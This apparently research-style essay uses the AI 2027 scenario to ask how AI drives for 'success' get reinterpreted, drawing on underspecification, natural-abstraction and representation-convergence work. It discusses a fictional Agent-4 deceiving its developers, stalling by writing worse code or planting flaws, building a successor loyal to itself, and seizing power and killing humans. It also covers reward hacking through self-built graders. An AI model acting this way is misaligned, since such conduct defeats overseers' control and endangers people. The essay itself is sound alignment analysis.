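At this stage the drives interfere with each other. When the robot notices a diamond nearby, it may go and look at it and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred more, even though it could have acquired the hundred first and looked at the nearby one afterwards. Once the robot can foresee losses like this, its strongest drives all motivate it to rewrite itself to have one consistent set of priorities. Turner calls this the *values handshake*.

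He doesn't discuss choosing between rival readings of a drive, but the same process could do it. Suppose that an AI has to decide what counts as a task, and that two of its drives are at stake, with these made-up values:

| What counts as a task | Value to the drive for knowledge | Value to the drive for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem, including ones the AI sets itself | 10 | 0 |
| Only work that somebody else sets and grades | 2 | 10 |
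| Problems the AI sets itself, checked by a grader it has built | 8 | 7 |

If the drive for knowledge has 60% of the influence, the three readings score 6, 5.2 and 7.6. The AI chooses the third and builds itself a grader, which partly satisfies both drives. If it can't build one, it chooses the first reading. But if the two drives have equal influence, the first reading scores 5 and the second scores 6, so a small change in the drives' relative strength reverses the choice between those two readings. In Turner's account, only the drives active at the time take part in the handshake, so an AI that made this decision in the middle of a research project, with no evaluators around, might give the drive for approval little weight.

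Turner also argues that the robot doesn't need an exact definition of "diamond". It is drawn more strongly to things that fit its concept better, so as it gets smarter it will aim for typical diamonds and can ignore odd cases. If the concept of a task works like this, an AI would aim for typical tasks, in which somebody sets a problem, the AI solves it, the tests pass, the grader approves and the score goes up. It could then satisfy all the readings at once, and would have to choose between them only if that took too many resources.

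Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that an AI's drive for diamonds would stay the same after the AI reflected on it. Tasks that require thinking would also reinforce drives to understand the world or use memory efficiently, and rewards for approaching diamonds might produce drives for glittering things. What these drives became would depend heavily on how the AI resolved the conflicts between them. Soares observed that people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but they can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could decide to care more about distant people or less about people nearby. People may also side with the weaker of two feelings. Someone might greatly enjoy mocking an opposing group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease.

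Turner replied that an AI that judged most plans by their effect on diamonds would reject any plan to adopt values that led to fewer diamonds. Other drives could coexist with this one. If two drives only compete for resources, the AI can divide the resources, for instance by making diamonds from one kind of comet and staples from another. A drive is in more danger if it directly opposes stronger ones, as a taste for mocking people does in someone who is also kind. Turner still considered Soares's worry plausible.

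His reply works best when it is clear what a drive refers to. The robot can compare two plans by how many diamonds each would produce, but an AI can't compare plans by how much success each would preserve until something determines what success is. Its network would still respond more strongly to some descriptions of success than to others, and those responses might decide the outcome. But they would come from details of its training that nobody chose, which is closer to what Soares feared. Turner lists a similar problem among his open questions. If the robot discovers that it is a program running across a server farm, it is unclear what would count as being near a diamond, or whether its drive to be near one would still be active.

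Drives also may not be separate parties to a bargain. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), an essay on values and novelty, argues that a human value is not one piece of the brain, one concept or one plan. Someone who meets an old friend may feel warmth, but the feeling can fade without bringing back the habits that made up the friendship. The essay leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind would be different. If an AI's drive to succeed is spread across its habits of reading instructions, checking code and guessing what graders want, a bargain could preserve some of these habits and lose others, with no single drive that would work to prevent the loss.

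### Leaving the question to a successor

Agent-4 gives Agent-5 a goal that refers to Agent-4, so Agent-4 does not have to write down its own drives or decide what they are about. Its drive to succeed at the task therefore gets no new interpretation at first. Agent-5 does not need a view on what a task is, because it only has to protect Agent-4 and gather resources until Agent-4 decides.

This is a sensible way to gain time, but it makes the outcome depend on what "Agent-4" and "flourish" mean. In *AI 2027*, "Agent-4" refers to the whole collective of about 300,000 copies, and the individual copies don't mind being shut down. Once Agent-4 has rewritten itself as Agent-5, the name "Agent-4" could refer to the weights from before the rewrite, to the old copies that OpenBrain still uses as monitors, or to the ideas and working habits that the copies shared. It could even refer to Agent-5, as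 the continuation of Agent-4. In that case, Agent-5's goal would be to make the world safe for itself, and Agent-4's original drives might play no part in it.

It is also unclear what flourishing means. It could mean getting what Agent-4 wanted in October 2027 or what it would want after its soul-searching. By mid-2028, a century of subjective time has passed inside the Agent-5 collective. If copies of Agent-4 spent a similar amount of time on the question, their concepts could drift, or they could simplify their drives or bargain over them. The answer might then depend on how Agent-5 had set up the discussion.

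So Agent-4 has moved the ontological crisis, though part of it is now easier, because no discovery in physics will make it unclear which file a saved set of weights is. Agent-5 could keep the file, run it and ask it questions, but no file records what would count as flourishing.

In a response to the scenario on LessWrong, Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 would hand over power so readily. In the story, Agent-4 has about a month to make Agent-5 reliably loyal. Gatlen's intuitive estimates are a 7.4% chance that it would succeed and a 21.3% chance that it would believe it had. If Agent-4 wasn't confident, it would have a reason to stall. It might write worse code than it could, or allow a flaw into Agent-5, report it, and propose research to fix it. If Agent-4 didn't trust its methods, Gatlen thinks there is a 58.2% chance that such tactics would delay Agent-5 by at least three months.

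Agent-4 has some advantages over human developers. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that it can consider designs with literal copies of itself inside the successor. In Turner's story, the AI can read and edit its own weights, test changes on isolated copies and go back to an earlier version if its values drift. A goal that merely points to Agent-4 should also be easier to pass on than many conflicting drives. These advantages would help Agent-4 check that Agent-5 was loyal, but they would help less in checking that Agent-5 had understood "flourish" correctly, because Agent-4 doesn't yet know what the correct understanding is. Gatlen has the same difficulty when estimating how long it would take to extract and transplant an AI's values with more than 99% accuracy, adding "whatever that might mean".

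### The creatures that approve of everything

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, at least one of Agent-4's drives refers to something new by 2035. Agent-4's utopia contains human-like creatures, which the scenario describes as being to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like rooms all day and excitedly approve of whatever their readouts show, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

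During training, approval gave Agent-4 some information about its work, because an evaluator could also disapprove. The creatures always approve, so their approval carries no information. As in training, a human-like figure in an office looks at results and is pleased, but the creatures don't exercise judgment. A program that printed "excellent" would have used far fewer resources. Choosing the creatures would make sense if Agent-4 was aiming for a typical case of approval and had bargained away the part that could interfere with its research. The story doesn't explain how the choice came about, so this is only one possible explanation.

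A commenter on LessWrong argued that, given these creatures, killing the humans looks like a mistake by Agent-4's own standards. Agent-4 had not finished reflecting on its values when it built Agent-5, and its eventual utopia contains something shaped like a person. Agent-5 is supposed to be robustly loyal, so it shouldn't do anything that Agent-4 would regret on reflection. Agent-5 could have taken power and kept the humans alive, which seems more efficient than killing them and then breeding imitations. The commenter also asked when Agent-4 had lost the concern for human life found in so much of the writing it learned from.

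One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had depicted a fairly grim outcome. Agent-4 might have kept a moral rule against killing but found a way around it, such as deciding that the deaths didn't count because they were an unintended side effect of deploying Agent-5. That would be another case of a concept changing while its name stayed the same. But the team also thought it "quite plausible" that Agent-4, and so Agent-5, would care enough about people to keep almost all of them alive, perhaps with decent but strange and powerless lives. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly concede in a note to the scenario that Agent-4 might well care about human wellbeing to some extent.

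The commenter's objection is strongest if Agent-4 had not yet decided whose approval its drive was about. While it was still possible that only the approval of real people counted, Agent-5 had a reason to keep some of them alive, and keeping a small number would have taken very few resources. The objection is weaker if Agent-4 had already decided to seek approval from creatures that never disapprove, since real people sometimes do. In either case, Agent-4 has a partial safeguard in the story, because robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies for study or revival.

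## Why two AIs from different training runs may reinterpret the same drive differently

Suppose Agent-4 and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, both have a drive to succeed at tasks, and the two drives led to the same behaviour throughout training. The AIs could still choose very different futures later. Their tasks and graders may have differed, chance may have shaped their networks differently, they may learn things in a different order, and they may have different rules for settling conflicts between drives.

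### An invented example with three futures

The numbers in this example are made up. During training, every success involved a real result, a passed check and an evaluator's approval. Two AIs, A and B, later learn that a future could contain plenty of one and little of the others. Each AI values a future at

*V* = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂*c* + *w*₃*e*

Here *r*, *c* and *e* are the future's scores, from 0 to 1, for real results, passed checks and evaluators' approval. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ measure how much each score matters to the AI and add up to 1. A's weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and B's are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

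| Future | Real results | Passed checks | Approval | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real research | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 2. Trivial tasks with automatic checks | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 3. Creatures that approve of everything | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

For instance, A values real research at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65, but it chooses the trivial tasks, which might be billions of sums that a program marks as correct. B chooses the approving creatures. Both rank real research second, which leaves some room for a compromise.

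The AIs' behaviour in training would not have revealed this difference. If an attempt gets the same rating *s* for its result, its check and its approval, then *V* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)*s* = *s*, whatever the weights are. Both AIs would have ranked the attempts in the same order.

A small change in weights would also reverse A's choice. If 0.02 of its weight moved from passed checks to real results, it would value research at 0.656 and the trivial tasks at 0.654, so it would choose research. B prefers the creatures by a wide enough margin that a change of that size would not affect its choice.

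### Different tasks and graders

Kokotajlo expects some training tasks to have answers that a program can check and others to need AI evaluators. A and B could get their different weights from training on different mixes of these tasks. Suppose A's developers use mostly coding tasks, and a few faulty tests lead training to give passed checks more weight, as in the sales tax example. B's developers use more research reports, and the model that grades them sometimes gives a high score to a well-written report with weak results, so training gives approval more weight.

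Only the cases where result, check and approval differ can affect the weights, but a few may be enough to change which goal the AI learns, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of their training levels. Two developers could therefore use nearly the same tasks and still train different goals, if a few unusual tasks differed.

The instructions that come with a task can also affect which drive a model learns, as they did when Anthropic's researchers told a model that cheating was acceptable. Two companies could therefore reward the same behaviour but produce different drives because they described it differently to their models.

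An AI's usual work may also affect which distinctions it finds useful. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, point out that cooks put tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have more reason to put them with oranges. Neither grouping is wrong, because they serve different purposes. An AI that spends most of its time on code might similarly find it natural to group together all programs that pass their tests, regardless of who likes them.

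Different tasks don't always lead AIs to different interpretations, though. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes faults that any model with the same training would have a reason to learn. In one case, an AI that diagnosed skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training photographs, so another network trained on those photographs would probably use them too. If OpenBrain's and DeepCent's graders both preferred confident reports to accurate ones, their AIs could gradually come to interpret success in the same way, even though neither company intended it.

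### Chance in training

Even with the same tasks and graders, training can have more than one good solution. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new cases of the familiar kind. They compare this to a set of equations with too few equations for its unknowns. The invented example has this form, because training cases in which result, check and approval always agree tell us only that

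*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 1

This is one equation with three unknowns. A's weights satisfy it, and so do B's.

Something else then has to determine which solution training finds, and one candidate is the *random seed*. This number controls the training software's random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the seed. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary tests, but in every application the researchers found signs that the models differed on *stress tests*, which are tests of how a model behaves in situations that ordinary tests do not cover.

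The clearest example comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. In 100 separate runs, they further trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same copy of BERT and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer that chose the answer.

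All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The models scored between 0% and 66% on pairs like these, with subject and object swapped, and averaged 19%, well below the 50% that guessing would achieve.

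None of the models got more than 4% right on one kind of passive sentence, where the shortcut also fails. Most of them had a strong tendency to use the shortcut, and they differed mainly in how well they had learned to avoid it on certain kinds of sentence. Two AIs might similarly agree on many new cases of "success" while disagreeing sharply on a few.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training could have reached many equally good solutions, and that small accidents determined which one it reached. Researchers often picture training as a walk downhill through a landscape in which lower ground means fewer errors. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the models that used grammar and the models that relied on shortcuts lay in separate valleys. If two AIs' interpretations of success lay in separate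 valleys, more of the same training might leave them there, since crossing to the other valley would not necessarily reduce either AI's errors.

Small differences between runs are weaker evidence. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of test examples, so most of the variation came from which examples were in the test. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, which suggests that its runs really had learned to perform differently. McCoy's scores on swapped sentences had a standard deviation of 17 points, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of examples.

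The design of a network can also remove the effect of chance. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on examples that fit two rules equally well. For some types, every copy learned the same rule, while for others the rule varied from copy to copy. If OpenBrain and DeepCent used a design that strongly favored one reading of success, their AIs might both adopt that reading even though training never required it.

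### The order of discoveries

*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) describes an isolated island where all the birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves". They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive, and they have never had to decide whether an ave is a bird or a flying thing. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* explains that Jackman adapted the story from a case the philosopher Mark Wilson published in 1982.

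An islander named Edwin sees an aeroplane overhead. It flies, so he calls it an ave. When it lands and he finds it is a machine, he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he had first found the aeroplane on the ground, he would have decided it was not an ave, and on seeing it take off, he would have concluded that some things other than aves can fly. He ends up knowing the same facts about aeroplanes either way, but "ave" means "flying thing" in the first case and "bird" in the second. In each case, he thinks he has always used the word in that sense.

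Jackman attributes the difference to what has become established in Edwin's thinking. Once Edwin has classified the aeroplane, he keeps that judgment and gives up whichever old belief conflicts with it. An AI's concept of success could change in the same way. Suppose one AI sees that some code passes its tests, counts this as a success, and then learns that every evaluator disliked the code. It might conclude that a success doesn't need anyone's approval. Another AI reads the evaluators' complaints first and counts the code as a failure. When it learns that the tests passed, it might conclude that passing tests is not enough for success.

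The meaning of scientists' words can also depend on the order of discovery. Around 1820, naturalists named a kind of zebra in Kenya "Grant's zebra". They later named a different-looking kind in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They discovered only afterwards that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and that one shades into the other. Jackman thinks that if naturalists had explored the Zambezi before reaching the zebras further south, "Grant's zebra" would probably have come to mean the whole species.

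Even a very intelligent AI could show these effects. According to probability theory, an ideal reasoner ends up with the same beliefs whatever order it learns the evidence in. Edwin's beliefs about what aeroplanes are like already don't depend on the order. The order affects only which things he counts as aves, and the facts don't settle that. Similarly, an AI could understand tests and evaluators perfectly, and its history could still affect what it counts as success.

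Jackman draws the stronger conclusion that later use of a word can help determine what it meant all along. On this view, an islander who died before the aeroplane arrived may have meant "flying thing" because Edwin later used the word that way. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* rejects this view. It argues that Edwin's sense of having always meant the same thing would require a belief that somehow took account of the aeroplane before he had seen one. It also suggests that, when the aeroplane landed, Edwin might more naturally stop calling it an ave or be unsure what to call it. If AIs respond that way, the order of their discoveries will matter less.

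The dispute about past meanings makes little practical difference to an AI, because it has to act on the concept it has now. Edwin's confidence matters more, because if both AIs felt that they had only discovered what success had always been, neither would have an obvious reason to suspect that its own history had determined its interpretation.

Jackman does limit how far a concept can be extended. He thinks a word keeps its meaning as long as people settle on a use that preserves enough of their established beliefs, and no rival use would preserve significantly more. "Bird" and "flying thing" both pass this test, but "fish" would not. An AI that began with our concept of success would probably not come to apply it to piles of sand. Even so, the three readings in the invented example fit training equally well but lead to very different worlds.

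Kokotajlo thinks that goals in very new situations may depend on accidents of history, and compares them to the opinions students form in a first philosophy class. Two friends with similar backgrounds and values may disagree strongly about trolley problems or utopias. Either friend might also have reached a different opinion if they had watched a different science-fiction film the night before, or if someone they had a crush on had reacted differently to the question.

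### Different rules for settling conflicts

Two AIs can also agree on which features no longer occur together and disagree about what to do next. Shapiro and Roberts discuss the word "mother". People used to take for granted that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, and she usually raised it too. Modern medicine can divide these roles between different women, and the old use of the word doesn't determine which of them is the mother. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term *open texture* to mean that however carefully people define a word, they may meet a case that the definition doesn't settle.

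People can decide that the word "mother" applies to only one of the women, let it mean different things in different contexts, or introduce new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". An AI could similarly decide that success means passing checks, count different things as success in different settings, or replace the idea of success with separate drives for results, checks and approval.

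A and B use what Kokotajlo calls a *weighted compromise*, in which an agent always cares about several things and balances them. He contrasts this with an *if-else compromise*, in which an agent pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others. His example is a person who follows an activist group's values when volunteering and their employer's values at work. Because this person keeps the two sets of values separate, they may never notice a cheap way for the company to help the cause.

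Suppose another AI counts passed checks as success when it works alone, and approval as success when somebody is reviewing its work. Its plan for the far future would then depend on the setting in which it happened to make the plan. It would choose the trivial tasks if it was working alone, and the approving creatures if somebody was reviewing its work.

Changing the rule can also make AIs agree. If A and B each chose the future whose lowest rating was highest, both would choose real research, because its lowest rating is 0.2 and that of every other future is 0.1. But two AIs that both had A's weights would disagree if one used this rule and the other added up weighted scores.

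AIs might move towards the same kind of rule as they improve themselves. Kokotajlo notes that an agent with different goals in different contexts can often serve each goal better by rewriting itself to pursue a weighted compromise. The activist employee, for example, would stop missing those easy opportunities. But the AI would still have to choose the weights, which might depend on how strong each drive was when it made the change.

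### Whether more thought would bring the AIs together

The experiments with BERT show that models with similar training scores can behave very differently in new situations. They are much weaker evidence of what a superintelligent AI would do after years of reflection. BERT had no plans or drives, could not examine its own shortcuts, and is tiny by current standards. A more capable model can work out that the doctor visiting the lawyer doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, so better reasoning should make models' answers to such questions more alike.

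Questions about what success should mean may have no correct answer. A and B could each learn every fact about the three futures and still keep their weights. More thought could reduce the difference between them if both came to prefer the same simple principle, or increase it if each made its existing preferences more consistent.

Human learners sometimes converge and sometimes diverge. McCoy and colleagues note that children hear very different sentences but tend to arrive at similar rules of grammar. Kokotajlo gives the example of philosophy students, who have much in common and still disagree. It is not obvious which example is the better model for an AI reinterpreting its drives.

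Agent-4 could investigate the accidents that shaped its view in ways that students can't. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team considers asking Agent-3 the same question twice, wiping its memory in between and changing the framing. The team would treat inconsistent answers as suspect. Agent-4 could similarly give its copies the same discoveries in different orders and see whether they reach the same view of success. If they did, the order probably wouldn't matter much. If they didn't, Agent-4 would know that its own view was partly an accident, but it would still need a way to choose between the views.

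This method would also miss any accident that affected all the copies, because copies with the same weights share the effects of their training tasks and random seed. To find out how much the tasks and seed mattered, Agent-4 would have to train new AIs from scratch or study DeepCent-2. Human developers could do something similar on a smaller scale by training several versions of a model with different seeds and asking each to choose between unfamiliar futures. The answers would show how the models currently respond, but not what they would want after much longer reflection.

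### The stolen ancestor

There is one good reason to expect the American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* to be more alike than two AIs from unrelated companies. DeepCent builds on the weights of Agent-2, which Chinese spies steal in February 2027, so some of Agent-2 may survive in DeepCent-2. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, but *AI 2027* does not make clear whether Agent-3 was trained from Agent-2's weights. Kokotajlo's supplement makes it more likely that it was, since it assumes that by this point developers usually keep training old models instead of starting from scratch.

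If both AIs descend from Agent-2, they may have inherited some of the same drives. Before the theft, OpenBrain had trained Agent-2 on video games, coding problems and research tasks. DeepCent also receives information about the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, and both companies want AIs that speed up AI research. The two AIs' networks and training tasks may therefore have been similar even after the companies began to work separately.

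All 100 of McCoy's models started from the same copy of BERT and went through the same examples only three times, yet they came to treat swapped sentences very differently. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models would have varied even more if each had started from its own version of BERT. That is some reason to think that a shared starting point helps models agree.

OpenBrain and DeepCent give their AIs much more separate training than that. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so its version starts to differ from the stolen one almost immediately. In the story, Agent-2 is mostly aligned with its developers' intentions, apart from some tendency to flatter people. Training after the theft makes Agent-3 and Agent-4 more seriously misaligned. DeepCent's later models may also keep little of the stolen one.

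Agent-5 is further removed from Agent-2, because Agent-4 gives it a substantially new design. The new design matters less for the American AI's goals, since Agent-5 is supposed to serve whatever Agent-4 wants. The more important factor is how much of Agent-4's idea of success had already formed by February 2027. If Agent-2 had learned to want success but had never met a case where results, checks and approval conflicted, both AIs could have inherited that drive and still reinterpreted it separately.

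## Whether separately trained AIs come to share the same concepts

Rival companies trained Agent-4 and DeepCent-2, but both AIs have to predict the same world. A world model with no concept of magnets or tax inspectors will predict less accurately than one that has them, so the two AIs' concepts may become more alike as their predictions improve. If a drive then lost its old referent, both AIs would have the same possible new ones, though it is much less certain that they would choose the same one.

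### Natural abstractions

A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but how far it turns is almost all that affects the next gear, a few centimetres away. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that most of the physical world is like this, and that people's ordinary concepts are mostly short summaries of the information that matters at a distance. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

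Wentworth doesn't expect every mind to use every natural concept. In the discussion of a 2021 post, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he gives the example of people on a tropical island who never need a concept of snow. But he thinks there are gaps between natural concepts, so two people who both think about snow won't have slightly different concepts of it. This would explain how we learn what a word means from only a few examples. Wentworth also thinks such concepts survive discoveries about the things they refer to. For example, people kept their concept of a tree after they looked at wood under a microscope and saw cells.

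One commenter replied that concepts depend on what people use them for. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a journey by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. They have great difficulty with maps drawn from above, and some Western anthropologists wrongly took the third island for an emergency refuge. The commenter also pointed to American law, which once gave landowners all the space above their land. When aeroplanes made it possible to cross someone's land without disturbing them, the law changed so that owners couldn't forbid it. People changed the concept of ownership by asking what they wanted from it. If goals often shape concepts in this way, that weakens the hope that shared concepts will produce shared goals.

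Another commenter thought the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, since our concept of justice probably owes a lot to human instincts and their evolutionary history. Among concepts an AI might learn during training, "the tests passed" seems more like trees and "success" more like justice.

### When one agent's concept must exist for another

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts carry over to another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent explains its observations with a *latent variable* (*Λ*ᴬ for Alice and *Λ*ᴮ for Bob), which is something it can't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin.

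The theorem requires both latents to satisfy a condition called *mediation*. Once an agent knows the value of its latent *Λ*, learning about *X*₁ tells it nothing more about *X*₂:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *Λ*) *P*(*X*₂ | *Λ*)

A latent satisfies *redundancy* if an agent could work it out from either part of the world alone:

*Λ* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas that has settled down in a sealed box is very close to being one. A thermometer in either half of the box gives the same reading, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules on the right from the exact motion of those on the left.

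The theorem is that Alice can be sure *Λ*ᴬ is a function of *Λ*ᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if *Λ*ᴬ is natural. If *Λ*ᴬ is natural, each of the two parts of the world contains the information in it. Bob's latent must capture everything the two parts have in common, so it contains that information too. Conversely, Bob may use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure her latent is a function of his only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine it. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the agents have the same concept, though they may represent it differently.

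The result holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same again. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, unless the coin is almost fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing either batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

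The theorem applies to a drive for positive feedback. Let *X*₁ be the test report on a piece of code and *X*₂ the reviewing model's comments. Suppose the two always agreed during training about whether the attempt went well, and had nothing else in common. "It went well" is then a natural latent, and any AI that can explain the link between reports and comments must have a concept that determines whether the attempt went well. But suppose that half of the attempts the AI later meets pass the tests, and the reviewer contradicts the tests one time in 20. An agent that knows only the review now has about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the test result, and "it went well" no longer has a single meaning. The theorem guaranteed a shared concept for the cases where the two agreed, and in those cases the drive did not need re-grounding.

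The two AIs would probably also share the newer concepts. Test results also appear in the score file and the training logs, and a reviewer's approval shows in several of its comments. "The tests passed" and "the reviewer approved" could therefore each be a natural latent over those records. Both AIs would then have both concepts, but the theorem gives neither AI a reason to prefer one over the other.

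Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't show that real minds use them. *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's earlier work, separates the claim that many minds learn similar concepts from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes those concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's evidence that minds learn similar concepts is mostly informal. They point out that people can talk to each other, babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers can often merge parts of different neural networks. They also expect any system with limited capacity to favour natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that still explains what the parts have in common.

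### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) covers whole systems of concepts instead of one concept at a time. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is for the clerk to fetch as little text as possible. If the notebooks on fluids and on animal populations both included the basics of calculus, the clerk would fetch that material twice for a visitor who asked about both. Calculus should therefore get its own notebook with both tags.

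*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each word. An agent could store each word whole, which takes two bits per word because each one repeats the topic. It could instead store the topic once, tagged with all three words. Or it could mistakenly tag the topic with only words 2 and 3, and then have to store word 1 whole.

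| How the agent stores the data | Cost to recall word 1 | Cost to recall words 1 and 2 | Cost to recall all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word whole | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| Topic tagged with all three words | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 2 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |

Only the correctly tagged topic reaches the lowest cost for every question. Eisenstat proved that any two systems close enough to the lowest cost for every question must contain approximately the same concepts. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. The general guarantee is a bit weaker, because a concept in one system may match a concept in the other only when combined with the broader concepts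 above it.

A perfect condensation is possible only if any single item tagged with a concept reveals that concept, as any of Kirchner's words reveals the topic. Many kinds of data don't meet this condition. *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) gives the example of a random walk, a path that goes up or down by chance at each step. If two agents summarise the same walk by dividing it at different points, their variables don't match one to one, but a few of one agent's variables together roughly determine each of the other's. If AIs' concepts are related in this way, one AI's concept of approval might correspond to a small group of concepts in another AI, and a drive defined by that single concept in the first would be spread across the group in the second.

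The theorem also assumes that both agents want to answer the same questions. How often each question comes up makes little difference, but an agent that never had to answer anything about reviewers would not need a concept of them. Two AIs built to speed up AI research would share most of their questions. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, and wanted one in which minds can share concepts without there being a single correct way to describe the world. Demski points out that the mathematics so far does single out a correct set of concepts whenever its conditions hold.

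Kirchner used the cost measure to compare several ways of extracting concepts from small language models, and the measure ranked them fairly sensibly. He did not test whether two good systems of concepts agree, which is the most important question here.

### Measuring whether networks converge

When a neural network processes a picture or a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called *representations*. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of increasingly capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Huh and colleagues measured whether networks place the same items close together.

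One common measure takes each item, finds its *k* nearest neighbours in each network, and counts how many the two networks have in common:

overlap = |*N*₁ ∩ *N*₂| / *k*

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the two sets of neighbours. If "dog" has ten nearest neighbours in each network and four are the same, the overlap is 0.4. With 1,000 other items to choose from, chance alone would give about 0.01.

Researchers have since argued about how much of the apparent convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise the usual similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with those obtained after shuffling the items, so that one network's "dog" might be paired with another's "bridge". After the correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall shape disappeared. The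 networks still matched significantly in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Shi and colleagues showed that correcting this best match for chance can itself remove the trend, so it is still unclear whether the overall shapes converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend and those that lost it differ both in what they compare and in whether they measure neighbours or overall shape.

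Researchers disagree about what the results mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that some of the measured similarity may come from accidental correlations, and suggests judging a representation partly by the tasks a network uses it for. Most studies have looked at networks that handle pictures or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has examined networks that predict the results of actions, an ability an AI needs in order to plan.

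Networks may also resemble each other because they learned from the same human writing and photographs. If so, OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs are no less likely to share ordinary concepts, since both presumably trained on much of the same internet data. But the resemblance between existing networks would be less useful as evidence about concepts the AIs develop later, for things nobody has written about. An ontological crisis late in the story would probably involve some of these later concepts.

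### Translating between networks without a dictionary

The most striking evidence for shared structure comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An *embedding model* turns text into a list of several hundred numbers, and two such models usually produce lists with nothing obvious in common. Jha and colleagues built a program, vec2vec, that translates one model's lists into the other's without any examples of the same text encoded by both models.

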